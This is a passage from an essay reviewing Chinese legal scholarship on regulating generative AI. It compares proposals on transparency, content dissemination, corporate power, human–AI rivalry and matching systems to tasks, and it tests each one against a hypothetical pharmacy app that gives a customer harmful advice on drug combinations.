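- **Transparency.** Ethical governance would help where no one can fully explain how a model works.

Qin uses the same layers as Zhang Linghan but does not share her proposal to create a new legal object before working out the duties. Qin's reform is easier because regulators could begin by amending rules they already enforce.

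The third remedy, ethics review, is the least convincing. Before the pharmacy's app went on sale, an ethics committee could have asked whether it should answer questions about drug combinations at all, and that might well have prevented the customer's injury. But once she is in hospital, she needs to know what went wrong and which company could have stopped it, and an ethics review is a poor substitute for that explanation.

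Zhao Jingwu (赵精武) also published a critique in 2023 of theoretical errors in governing the risks of generative AI applications. The title alone does not make clear which errors Zhao means or what the law should regulate instead.

### Content and corporate power

*行政法如何应对生成式人工智能* (2024), by Kang Xiao (康骁), also concerns administrative law, the field of the journal that published Han's paper. Kang divides the subject into algorithms, training data and content, and argues that the Interim Measures rank too low in the hierarchy of Chinese law to solve the problems in these areas.

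Kang proposes a duty to explain algorithms to users and a new safety assessment for algorithms. Control over an algorithm may be spread across several companies, so he would design supervision around the relationships between them. For training data, he would improve access to public data and create a filing system that gives regulators a record of what companies had used. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* relies more than Kang does on widening fair use, so that companies may use more copyrighted and personal data.

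Kang comes closer to the human–machine relationship when he discusses content. He observes that a generative system produces new content together with its user, and he would regulate the production of content leniently and its dissemination strictly. This makes sense for a false news story, which does little harm if the person who generated it deletes it but may do serious harm if they post it to two million people.

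A rule that becomes strict only at dissemination would come too late for the pharmacy's customer, because the app's answer harmed her although no one else ever read it. The same problem arises with medical, legal and financial advice, where the harm depends on whether the user relies on the answer rather than on how many people see it. Kang's safety assessment might still catch the error, but only if the assessors examined how customers use the advice.

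Yuan Zeng (袁曾, 2024), in *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应*, argues that current governance concentrates on algorithms and neglects the overall duties of those responsible. Yuan calls AI a tool of production, but one with humanlike abilities to reason and act, and argues that private technology capital is becoming the real holder of power in digital space. Yuan also says that new problems in intellectual property, criminal law and data use have already gone beyond existing law, whereas Liu Yanhong had argued nearly the opposite in 2019.

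Yuan seems most concerned with the relationship between people and the companies behind the machine. Han's 2024 remark about unequal digital capabilities makes a similar point. The pharmacy's customer can't inspect the model, run her own tests or negotiate the app's terms, while the companies can do all three. This inequality is a good reason to put most duties on the companies, but it doesn't determine what those duties should be, since a powerful company and a weak one could cause the same injury with the same answer.

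### Humanity and AI as rivals

Cheng and Gong describe the human–machine relationship on a much larger scale, arguing that advances in large language models are producing a new type of intelligent entity in "species-level antagonism" with human collectives. They base its governance on humanism, a philosophy centred on human needs and values. They also point out that emergent abilities allow a model's performance to carry over from one area of society to another, so AI's effects can spread beyond one industry.

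In their work on trust, Tan Zuocai and the team of Wang Liang and Liu Yufei worry about a person who relies too much on a system, whereas Cheng and Gong worry about humanity's position in relation to AI as a whole. Some harms are visible only on the larger scale. If every pharmacy in a city replaced its pharmacists with an app, each customer might find the app convenient, but the city would have no one left to notice the app's mistakes.

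But "antagonism" implies more than this. Rivals normally have conflicting interests, and a model's greater capability does not by itself show that it has interests. The term also poorly describes what happened to the customer, who was harmed because she trusted the app. A law designed mainly to defend humanity against a rival could overlook ordinary users who are comfortable with the machine.

Humanism is also compatible with quite different AI laws. Zhang Linghan combines it with the aim of promoting AI development, while someone who accepts Cheng and Gong's account of antagonism might want to slow development down and could also call the resulting law human-centred.

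### Matching the system to the task

*中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀 (Twenty-First Century), rejects the long list of risks as a starting point. It criticises calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation for treating AI as a single thing and assuming that risks which may arise at different stages will all arise at once.

The article instead traces many of the risks to a mismatch between intelligence and ability. The Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, combines 智 (roughly, intelligence or wisdom) with 能 (ability). People normally have the two together, but technology can strengthen ability separately. The article therefore proposes that law should seek a fit between ability, intelligence and the task (事).

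This is a plausible account of the pharmacy's app, which can write a fluent answer about any medicine without recognising that this customer is in danger. The pharmacy chain could let the app answer questions about opening hours and stock but send questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist. A regulator could require this split without deciding whether the app is a tool or a subject.

It is hard to measure whether a system fits its task. Suppose the app correctly answers 990 out of 1,000 test questions about drug combinations. That score is evidence of ability, but it isn't obvious what further test would measure 智. The right threshold also depends on who is asking. A pharmacist who knows the common interactions could use the app as a reminder and catch most of the ten errors, while the customer with the sore knee would probably catch none. A regulator therefore can't judge whether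 the system fits the task without knowing who will use it.
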